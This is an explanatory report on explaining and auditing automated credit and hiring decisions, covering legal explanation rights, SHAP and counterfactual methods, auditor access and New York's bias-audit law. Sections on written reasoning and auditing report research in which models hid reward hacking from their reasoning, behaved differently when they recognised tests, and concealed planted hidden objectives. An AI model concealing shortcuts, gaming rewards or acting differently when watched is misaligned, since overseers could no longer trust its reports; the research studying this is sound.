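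CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty to give specific reasons remains, because it comes from the Act and the regulation, which the circulars only interpreted. The law firm Venable, in *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), suggests that firms document how their policies follow the law itself, and expects federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits to continue. NCLC (2025), an American consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. A lender would be unwise to stop checking its reasons because the circulars were withdrawn.

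### A €10 phone contract in Austria

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her a poor risk. When she asked how, the firm sent her a score that suggested very good credit standing and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that the firm's answer did not match the profile behind the refusal. The court's expert thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the firm's account.

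The case reached the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, as *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives someone subject to a fully automated decision with serious effects the right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to follow it. The firm must give this explanation even if the process is complex. The judges thought the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

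Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected it from saying more. The judges ruled that a firm making this argument must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. This is probably the most useful part of the judgment for auditing, because it lets the authority or court compare the explanation with the model even if the applicant cannot.

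The firm that supplies a score cannot easily avoid the duty to give reasons by pointing out that the phone company made the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives the score draws strongly on it.

The AI Act adds a right to explanation that covers decisions in which a person took part. Under the European Union's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), someone seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer of most kinds of high-risk system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A bank would have to give such an explanation to an applicant whom a loan officer refused after looking at a model's score. The article applies only where other EU law does not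 already give the same right.

It is not clear whether applicants can use Article 86 yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, notes that the 2026 amendments did not change the Act's general start date. Article 86 is outside the chapter whose duties the amendments postponed, so on a literal reading the right already exists. A bank could argue that the rules defining a high-risk credit model do not apply until December 2027, so there is no high-risk system to explain yet. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the GDPR's understanding of the right carries over to the AI Act and asks the EU for clear guidelines.

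### Dividing a prediction among the factors

One of the most common ways to find the principal reasons comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for sharing a group's winnings among its members. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, a method that treats the factors in a model as the members and the prediction as the winnings. The *Shapley value* of factor *i* is

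φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

Here *n* is the number of factors, and the sum runs over every set *S* of factors that leaves out *i*, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of factors in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only those factors are known. The last bracket is the change in the prediction when factor *i* also becomes known. The fraction is the share of all orders of the *n* factors in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*, so the formula averages this change over all orders.

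Suppose a model predicts a default risk of 10% with neither income nor debt known, 20% with income, 30% with debt and 50% with both. There are two orders:

| Order | Points credited to income | Points credited to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 30 (from 20% to 50%) |
| Debt first | 20 (from 30% to 50%) | 20 (from 10% to 30%) |
| Average | 15 | 25 |

The values add up to 40 points, the whole difference between 10% and 50%, and the lender would name debt as the main reason.

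Low income alone adds 10 points, and high debt alone adds 20. The other 10 appear only when the two occur together, and the formula gives half to each. Shapley showed that his rule is the only one that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, but the even split is still a convention, not something the model computes. A lender that measured each factor by removing it from the full file would credit income with 20 points and debt with 30, which is also correct arithmetic.

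Real models raise two practical problems. With 30 factors there are more than a billion sets of factors, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of those sets, though faster exact methods exist for decision trees. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with data from other applicants, and the choice of applicants affects the result.

Suppose a model reads only income, and everyone in an applicant's postcode has the same income as she does. Her income raises her predicted risk from 10% to 30%. If the explanation software fills in missing facts using data from all applicants, it attributes all 20 percentage points to income and none to postcode. If it uses only applicants who match the facts already known, her postcode is as informative as her income, so it attributes 10 points to each. An American lender using the second method might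 cite her postcode as a reason, even though its model never scored it. The first method avoids that mistake, but it can create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of mortgage payments, for whom the model's output means very little.

### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* states what would have changed the decision, for example "we would have approved the loan if you had owed £3,000 less." Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to give people useful reasons without opening the model. Software searches for the applicant *x*′ most like the real applicant *x* whom the model would accept:

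minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′), subject to score(*x*′) ≥ cut-off

The function *d* measures the size of the change. Somebody has to decide whether owing £1,000 less is a bigger change than earning £2,000 more, and that choice affects the advice.

Unlike Shapley values, counterfactuals depend on the lender's cut-off. Suppose "not known" in the income and debt example meant giving the applicant a typical value. If the lender refuses anyone with a risk above 35%, either a typical income or a typical debt would have been enough to get her the loan. With a cut-off of 25%, a typical debt would have been enough but a typical income would not, and with a cut-off of 15%, she would have needed both. Her Shapley values are 15 for income and 25 for debt in all three cases, because they explain the 50% prediction and not the refusal.

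Anyone with black-box access can also check a counterfactual by submitting the altered application and seeing whether the model approves it. But a counterfactual may omit other factors that counted against the applicant. If she learns that £3,000 less debt would have been enough, she may never learn that her postcode also lowered her score. There are usually many counterfactuals for one refusal, and the firm chooses which to send. Some are useless, such as being ten years older. Others fail in practice because changing one input changes another. For example, a better-paid job raises her income but resets her time with her employer. The supplier may also have retrained the model by the time she applies again, so a lender should not present a counterfactual as a promise of approval.

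### Checking explanations against the model

A faithful explanation identifies what produced the output. The simplest check is to change the factors it names and see whether the output moves more than when other factors change. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), a study for the research centre FinRegLab, Laura Blattner and colleagues ran such tests on credit models, using tools from seven companies as well as free software. Some tools reliably found factors that drove refusals, even in complex models, but no tool did best on every test. These results are fairly encouraging for lenders, provided they test the tool they buy.

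In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's answer. When they replaced the model's learned weights with random numbers, the areas highlighted by some methods barely changed, so those highlights could hardly have explained what the model had learned.

Methods also disagree with one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied six popular methods to several kinds of data, including records of loan applicants. The methods often differed over which factors mattered most and sometimes over whether a factor had raised or lowered the prediction. Data scientists in the study mostly resolved these disagreements by using rules of thumb or favoring a familiar method.

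The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, since they may measure different things, as the two ways of crediting income with 15 or 20 points do. But a lender can run several and send out whichever result is most convenient. Sebastian Bordt and colleagues (2022) argue that after-the-fact explanations are therefore poorly suited to disputes in which the firm and the recipient have opposing interests. Researchers have also shown that a firm can make a discriminatory model's explanations look harmless.

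These objections are strongest when nobody checks the firm's explanations. A regulator could reduce the firm's freedom by making it commit to a method, settings and comparison group before it sees any decisions, and could then recalculate a sample of the explanations. The regulator would need access to the model, but not a theory of why it works. Rudin's objection that an approximation must be wrong somewhere would still apply, although the regulator would have some idea of how often it is wrong.

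### Why written reasoning is not a full record

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before it answers. A bank that used such a model to assess applicants might be tempted to send them an edited version of that text.

A model's written reasoning is part of what causes its answer, because the model takes in the words it has already written when it generates the next ones. But it also takes in the whole prompt, so a detail in an applicant's file can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. Each word also results from a very large number of internal calculations that the text doesn't show. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers, and an answer can be correct even if the reasoning leaves out what led to it.

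To test for omissions in a model's written reasoning, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. When Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

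*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. When the hint was an answer someone had suggested, the models acknowledged it in only 53.9% of cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a bank that stored only the answers would lose much of the evidence.

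The percentages depend heavily on the method used to judge faithfulness. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and they rated 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6% of them faithful. The strictest method checked whether the model had treated the hint as a reason, while the most lenient often accepted a mere mention. One model ranked first under the most lenient method and seventh under the strictest. A contract that required a supplier's model to be "80% faithful" would mean little unless it also specified the method.

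Quiz questions with planted hints also differ from lending, where nobody inserts a single misleading clue. And an incomplete record can still be useful. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) explains that language models tend to reason in words people can follow because they learned from text people wrote. The same team is preparing for models to stop reasoning this way.

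Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable record of what it did. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which announced Google's safety findings for that model, describes a case where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to get a good grade without properly doing the task. Over the training run, words to do with shortcuts became 61% rarer, so an auditor who counted mentions would have thought the model was improving. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

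This was a small run that was not used for any released model. But in a similar run without visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, according to a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall.

The same thing may happen without any penalty on shortcuts. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, models trained with a common setting that discourages them from drifting too far from their original outputs learned to take shortcuts while their reasoning described honest attempts to solve the problem. On 2 December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening.

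### What interpretability research can show an auditor

*Interpretability* research looks for the causes of a model's output in its internal values instead of its words. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a model added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. An auditor who relied on that description would have misunderstood how the model reached the correct answer.

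The method is a long way from explaining individual loan decisions. The researchers got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They needed hours to understand how the model handled a few dozen words, and a file of bank statements may contain thousands.

Auditors can learn more by asking narrower questions, especially if they change a model's internal values and observe the effect. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) tested language models that screened job applicants. In realistic conditions, interview rates differed between racial and gender groups by up to 12%, and the models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. The researchers then found patterns in the models' internal values that corresponded to race and gender. Neutralising these patterns reduced the gap to less than 2.5% in every case. This is much better evidence than a written denial, because it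 shows that the patterns affected the decisions. An auditor could run the same experiment on a language model that scores borrowers.

Anthropic used a similar method in 2025 while assessing Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. Behavioural tests alone could not have separated good conduct from awareness of the test in this way.

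These experiments all require white-box access, and they are better at finding a mechanism than at ruling one out. If an auditor neutralises the one pattern she has found for ethnicity and the decisions stay the same, the model may still be using another that she missed. Detectors for signs of lying in a model's internal values have the same weakness.

### Which duties an approximation can meet

An American lender can probably meet its duty to state principal reasons with a well-tested approximate explanation of its model. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way of ranking factors, and Shapley values serve much the same purpose as the comparisons it describes, as long as the software attributes the score only to factors that the model takes as inputs. The lender also needs evidence that the named factors affected the score, since the reasons must be accurate.

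In Europe, a counterfactual explanation can satisfy the GDPR if it is true of the model that made the decision. Explaining a simpler model that imitates the real one is riskier, because the Court of Justice of the European Union requires firms to explain the procedure "actually applied". Dun & Bradstreet's account of equal weighting was easy to understand, but apparently described a different result from the one that lost the customer her contract. Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires an explanation of the main elements of a decision, which leaves more room for approximation.

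A language model's explanation of its own decision is not good enough for either purpose, since it may omit the factor that mattered. A bank can avoid this problem by using the language model only to extract figures, such as monthly income and the number of missed payments, and making the decision with a readable scorecard. The scorecard would provide exact reasons, but the bank would lose any other information the language model might have found in the statements.

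No list of principal reasons can show that a lender does not discriminate. Suppose the four reasons in a refused applicant's letter each lowered her score by 8 points, and ten unlisted factors, all closely linked to ethnicity, each lowered it by 3. The unlisted factors lowered her score by 30 points in total, nearly as much as the 32 points from the listed reasons. American agencies warned in a joint statement, which NTIA quotes, that opacity can make it hard even for developers to know whether a system is fair. To check for discrimination, investigators would have to compare refusals and errors across groups and, where they have access, run experiments like that of Karvonen and Marks.

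A faithful explanation also does not make up for wrong data. If an applicant's file still lists a debt she has paid off, "too much debt" can be a faithful explanation for refusing her even though she should have been approved. The Court of Justice treats the right to check one's data as separate from the right to an explanation.

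## How much access an outside auditor needs

An auditor who wants to recalculate a lender's explanations, or to neutralise a pattern linked to ethnicity and see whether the decisions change, needs the supplier's cooperation. Suppliers usually offer less access than auditors ask for. Researchers have recently begun to measure how much the missing access matters, and it depends heavily on what the auditor wants to find out.

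### What an auditor can ask to see

An auditor of a language model could ask for any of the following:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The model's answers to her inputs | Compare answers across groups, try unusual inputs |
| Output probabilities | How likely the model was to give each possible answer | See how close a decision was without asking hundreds of times |
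| Internal activations | The numbers that the model's layers compute for an input | Look for patterns linked to lying or ethnicity |
| Weights | The learned numbers themselves | Run almost any test, including training the model further |
| Training data | The material the model learned from | Find missing groups, trace faults to their source |
| Documents and staff | Code, design records, internal test results, interviews | Choose tests that the firm has not run |

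*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for any access between black-box access and full white-box access, which includes the weights. It uses "outside-the-box" for access to information about how a firm built and uses the model. An auditor could have plenty of this information and still be unable to run the model.

Researchers do not use the terms "grey-box" and "white-box" consistently. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) count training the model on the auditor's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. An audit report is therefore more useful if it lists what the auditor could do with the model.

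Charnock and colleagues also treat time as a form of access. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models suggests at least 20 business days for most outside evaluations, but the evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have but can seldom design new ones or repeat the ones that failed.

The Code requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information (AL1) to white-box access with comprehensive information (AL3). They think AL1 corresponds to what the Code calls "best practice" and might suit a minor update or a low-risk model. If regulators agreed, a developer could satisfy the Code in those cases while showing evaluators very little. A separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels, rates how much confidence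 an audit supports.

### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who sees only outputs cannot do a rigorous audit. She cannot test every possible input, so she has to guess which ones matter, and she will probably miss a fault that appears only on rare inputs. For example, someone could train a credit model to approve any application that contains a particular phrase, and no ordinary set of test applications would include that phrase. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place.

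An auditor who has the model's weights can search for failures more systematically. She calculates how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, changes the input in the direction that brings the output closest to a failure, and repeats. This works well for images but is harder with text, because words can't be changed by tiny amounts. She can make small changes to the model's internal activations instead. She can also train the model further to see whether it still has a dangerous ability despite its safety training. Researchers have undone most of the safety training in some language models by training them on a small number of harmful examples.

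White-box access may also help show that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A thousand even-handed answers would not rule this out. If the auditor could not tell from the model's internal values whether a user had said she was liberal or conservative, that would be much stronger evidence that the model does not do this. It would not be proof, since the auditor might have missed a signal.

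Outside-the-box access can reveal problems that no test of the model would. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful material and child abuse content that others had overlooked. Reading a firm's own test results also saves an auditor from repeating the tests.

Casper and colleagues warn that a weak audit can do harm, because customers and regulators may trust a system more after an audit that could not have found its faults. This is a good reason to publish what access the auditor had along with her verdict. Their paper does not establish how much access a given audit needs, because it mainly surveys what each technique can do and does not measure how many more faults an auditor would find with it.

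### Why firms refuse

Firms mostly cite trade secrets as the reason to limit an auditor's access. The concern is valid, because even modest access can leak information. Researchers have worked out details of commercial language models' architecture from output probabilities alone. Evaluators may also learn how to get around a model's safeguards, and that knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time and can delay a release.

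Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working inside their firms could take proprietary information to rivals, and sought significant control over what those evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive had said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed within days. A source told Reuters that the information outsiders need to judge a model's risk can overlap with what laboratories regard as crucial intellectual property, so the two sides end up arguing over redactions.

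Firms may also want to hide poor work. Casper and colleagues note that an audit exposing it could damage a firm's reputation or lead to lawsuits. An outsider cannot easily tell this motive from a legitimate worry about secrets, because a firm would give the same explanation in both cases.

Outside experts have responded with their own demands. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton backed a letter in September that set conditions for placing evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026). *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that more than 100 experts signed a public letter on independent oversight.

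### Measuring a difference between two groups

For some questions the outputs are enough, provided the auditor has plenty of them. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between two groups in a model's average prediction. If a lender approves 55% of men and 48% of women, the gap is 7 percentage points. An auditor who estimates it from a sample will be off by chance, and the typical size of that error is the standard error:

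standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two approval rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applications from each group. With 100 queries split equally and approval rates near one half, the standard error is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. With 10,000 queries, it is 1 point. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the truth, so an auditor measuring the 7-point gap would usually get between −13 and 27 points with 100 queries, and between 5 and 9 with 10,000.

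Halving the sampling error takes four times as many queries. A supplier that limits an auditor to a few hundred queries can therefore prevent her from finding a moderate gap, even if it gives her the model's weights.

The standard error also depends on how the queries are split between groups. If the 10,000 queries are real applications and only 500 come from a minority, it rises to about 2.3 percentage points. With black-box access the auditor can invent equal numbers of applicants from each group, but the result then depends on whether they resemble the real ones.

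A parity gap does not by itself prove discrimination, since the two groups may differ in income or existing debt. To investigate, the auditor would need the lender's records on applicants and repayments, which are more likely to help her than the model's weights.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues tested how far more data and computing power can make up for less access. They used a neural network, called a *probe*, in place of an auditor and trained it to carry out three kinds of audit. For each kind, they varied three resources:

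- **Access:** The probe saw only the model's output, then also its raw score or word probabilities, then its internal layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.
- **Data:** The researchers changed the number of queries or transcripts.
- **Computing power:** They changed the number of parameters in the probe.

They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices. Because they already knew the right answers, they could score each audit.

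In the first audit, the probe estimated the demographic parity gap of small models with five inputs each. The researchers had trained 1,650 of these models, rewarding some for treating two groups differently and penalising others for it. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries. More queries reduced its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points when the probe was reasonably large. A larger probe reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3.

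The finding about data fits the sampling arithmetic. The finding about computing power is less convincing as advice for auditors, because an auditor can compare two approval rates with a calculator, whereas the probe had to learn that comparison from the raw data. With 100 queries, some of the smaller probes had layers only one or two units wide, so their poor results are not surprising.

### Checking whether the firm returned the real answer

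The second audit concerned cheating, since a firm that knows an auditor is watching might report a different answer from the one its model gave. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 more small models and replaced half of the responses with the model's response to another input, chosen so that the prediction flipped.

They scored the probe by its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The probe gives each response a suspicion score, and the AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen false response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Suppose two false responses score 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The false response scores higher in three of the four false-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a probe that scored every false response above every honest one would give 1.

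When the probe had access only to the prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the amount of data or computing power. An "approve" looks the same whether the model gave it to this applicant or to another one. Averaged over all amounts of data and computing power, the raw score added 0.08 and the last internal layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer, which is closest to the input and probably keeps more information about it, added 0.05.

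The researchers had made the cheating hard to detect by choosing substitute inputs about which the model was similarly confident. When they instead used the nearest input with the opposite prediction, the raw score was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. So the access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the cheater hides it.

Their auditor also had no independent record of the model's behaviour. A real auditor might resubmit applications that a lender has already logged and compare the new scores with the original decisions. This requires only black-box access, provided the model normally gives the same score for the same input and the supplier has not updated it. It could catch a supplier that shows auditors a better-behaved model than the one its customers use.

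### Detecting lies in language models

For the third audit, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models with between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each model had answered questions about whether simple statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe saw the question and the answer but not the instructions, and had to decide whether the answer was a lie. With the largest probes, the average AUROC across the four models was:

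| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus six internal layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A probe with access to one internal layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers. Adding more layers helped little, except on the Mistral model. Making the probe 25 times larger raised its score by at most 0.035, and a simple statistical method did about as well as the neural network almost everywhere. A firm that refuses to hand over its weights might still agree to reveal the activations of a single layer, and this particular audit would be only slightly less effective.

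But the probes' average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not seen in training, even with full access and the most data. In one of the new tests, models answered a multiple-choice question differently when the user had harmful intentions than they did in neutral conditions. The probes scored 0.49 on the Llama model and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More data made the results slightly worse on average. The probes may have learned to recognise signs that a model had been told to lie. An auditor worried about lies a model was not told to tell should expect results closer to 0.67 than to 0.99.

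Even a lie detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can raise many false alarms when lies are rare. It might catch 90% of lies while flagging 5% of honest answers. If 10 of a model's 10,000 answers were lies, the detector would flag 9 of them along with about 500 honest answers, and someone would have to check them all.

### How far the simulated results apply

The first two audits used tiny models on artificial data, and a real credit model may have hundreds of inputs. The researchers could also train their probes on over a thousand models whose faults they knew, whereas a real auditor usually has one model and does not know its faults. Their measure of computing power counts only the size of the probe, not the computing power needed to run the model under audit. That can be considerable with AI agents, as the $400,000 of credits used in the Hugging Face inquiry suggests. On the other hand, a better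 method might achieve more with the same resources, so the scores are not an upper limit on what auditors can do.

These limits make the exact numbers a poor basis for a legal standard. The broader conclusion, that different audits have different requirements, is more robust because it follows partly from the questions being asked. An auditor needs many outputs to measure an approval rate, but she needs some other evidence to detect a substituted answer, which can look exactly like a real one. A regulator would do better to specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit than to set one level of access for all.

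### Searching for a hidden objective

Goyal and colleagues chose in advance what their probes would detect, but auditors often have to discover what is wrong with a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well people can do this. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the programs that grade models' answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the researchers had done to it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send inputs and read outputs, did not.

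The result supports the argument of Casper and colleagues, but only one team worked with limited access, so its failure could be due to bad luck or less skill. The successful teams also had both the model's weights and its training data. The data included documents that described the flaws, so a team could find them by searching the data without studying the weights. Auditors of an ordinary commercial model are unlikely to find its problems described in its training data.

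Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment of the same kind in *AuditBench*, with an AI agent as the auditor. They planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of a language model and trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard.

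With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second AI model to write many fragments of text, which the model under audit then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed internal values did worse. They helped somewhat with the easiest models, where the average success rate rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but one method meant to make the model more honest reduced overall success to 22.3%.

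This is some evidence against assuming that white-box access always leads to better audits. It does not show that the access is useless, since an auditor who has it can still use every black-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent sometimes neglected a tool, could not separate useful signals from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into the right guess. The agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a stronger agent or an experienced person might get more from the same tools. The best black-box tool also required control over the format of the text, which a firm may not give its ordinary customers.

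How the researchers planted a behaviour mattered at least as much as the choice of tool. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from examples and been trained most strongly not to disclose the behaviour. Nobody knows which group a model with an accidental fault would resemble more closely.

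### Giving access without giving away the model

A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let the auditor work through a *structured interface*. The auditor sends a test, such as a request to read one layer's activations for 10,000 applications, and receives only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the auditor can run any test but cannot copy the weights. In another version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model with mock data, and the developer then runs them on the real model and data.

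Some requests that look harmless could let an auditor reconstruct the model's weights, so the developer needs a way to object. But the developer could also object just to block a test that might embarrass it. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for adjudicating such disputes, which would have to be quick if the auditor had only 20 days.

Auditors who need more freedom can work in a secure room at the developer's premises. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically, escorts, rooms for reading documents, and logs of every file an auditor opens. However, the outside researchers in the Hugging Face inquiry found that working on site does not guarantee deep access.

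Contracts can add penalties for leaks. Casper and colleagues point out that developers already rely on confidentiality agreements with their own employees, whom rivals regularly try to recruit, so auditors under similar terms may be no riskier. Reuters reports that the laboratories have discussed stricter measures, such as having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. Staff could be less frank with an evaluator who is being watched. Limiting evaluators to one laboratory at a time would reduce the risk of leaks but make scarce specialists harder to hire.

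Cryptography may eventually make some of this access unnecessary. With a *zero-knowledge proof*, a developer can prove, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular answer. An auditor could then detect a substituted answer without seeing the model's internal layers. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools must become more efficient before developers can use them reliably on large models. These tools may become practical sooner for a credit model made of a few hundred decision trees, which needs far less computation than a language model.

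## Audit laws and the independence of auditors

Giving auditors better access does little good if a firm can choose not to be audited or can replace an auditor who criticises it. Some laws now make audits compulsory. Two of them, New York City's law on hiring software and the EU's law on large online platforms, have been in force long enough for researchers to judge how well compulsory audits work.

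### One ratio for hiring tools

New York's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes it as the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring systems. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

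The audit consists mainly of calculating *impact ratios*. For each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor divides the selection rate, which is the share of applicants the tool selected, by the selection rate of the most selected group. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 24 of 80 in another. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30, so the second group's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

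This works for opaque tools because the auditor needs only the outcomes and the applicants' sex and race. American regulators generally follow the *four-fifths rule*, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The four-fifths rule is unreliable for small groups. Two more successful applicants in the second group would have raised its ratio to 0.81. With so few applicants, the gap of 10 percentage points has a standard error of about 7, so it could easily be due to chance.

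### What New York's employers published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. New York City's Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets this test, so two employers with identical software can reach different answers. An outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool or considers its tool exempt.

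Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their ratios. A single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500, but publishing a bad ratio might encourage a discrimination case, which could cost much more.

The published audits also have serious gaps. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 44 reports containing 116 audits. About three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants. But the law lets auditors pool records from several employers, so an employer can post an audit that includes little or none of its own data. Another 16% of the reports used test data. Some of these auditors produced applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the results provide no information about the tool.

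Missing data can also change the result. In the example above, suppose the tool also assessed 20 people whose race the employer did not know. If they all belonged to the second group and the tool rejected them all, the group's selection rate would be 24/100 and its ratio 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the rate would be 44/100, higher than the first group's. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Under the worst-case assumption about missing applicants, 70% of the individual ratios could have been below 0.8. That assumption is extreme, but the figure was still 28% when they assumed missing applicants resembled the others.

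New York City did little to check compliance with its AI hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a review that the state comptroller published in December 2025. The city's enforcement agency had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The agency relied on complaints, but 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate.

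### Yearly audits of large platforms

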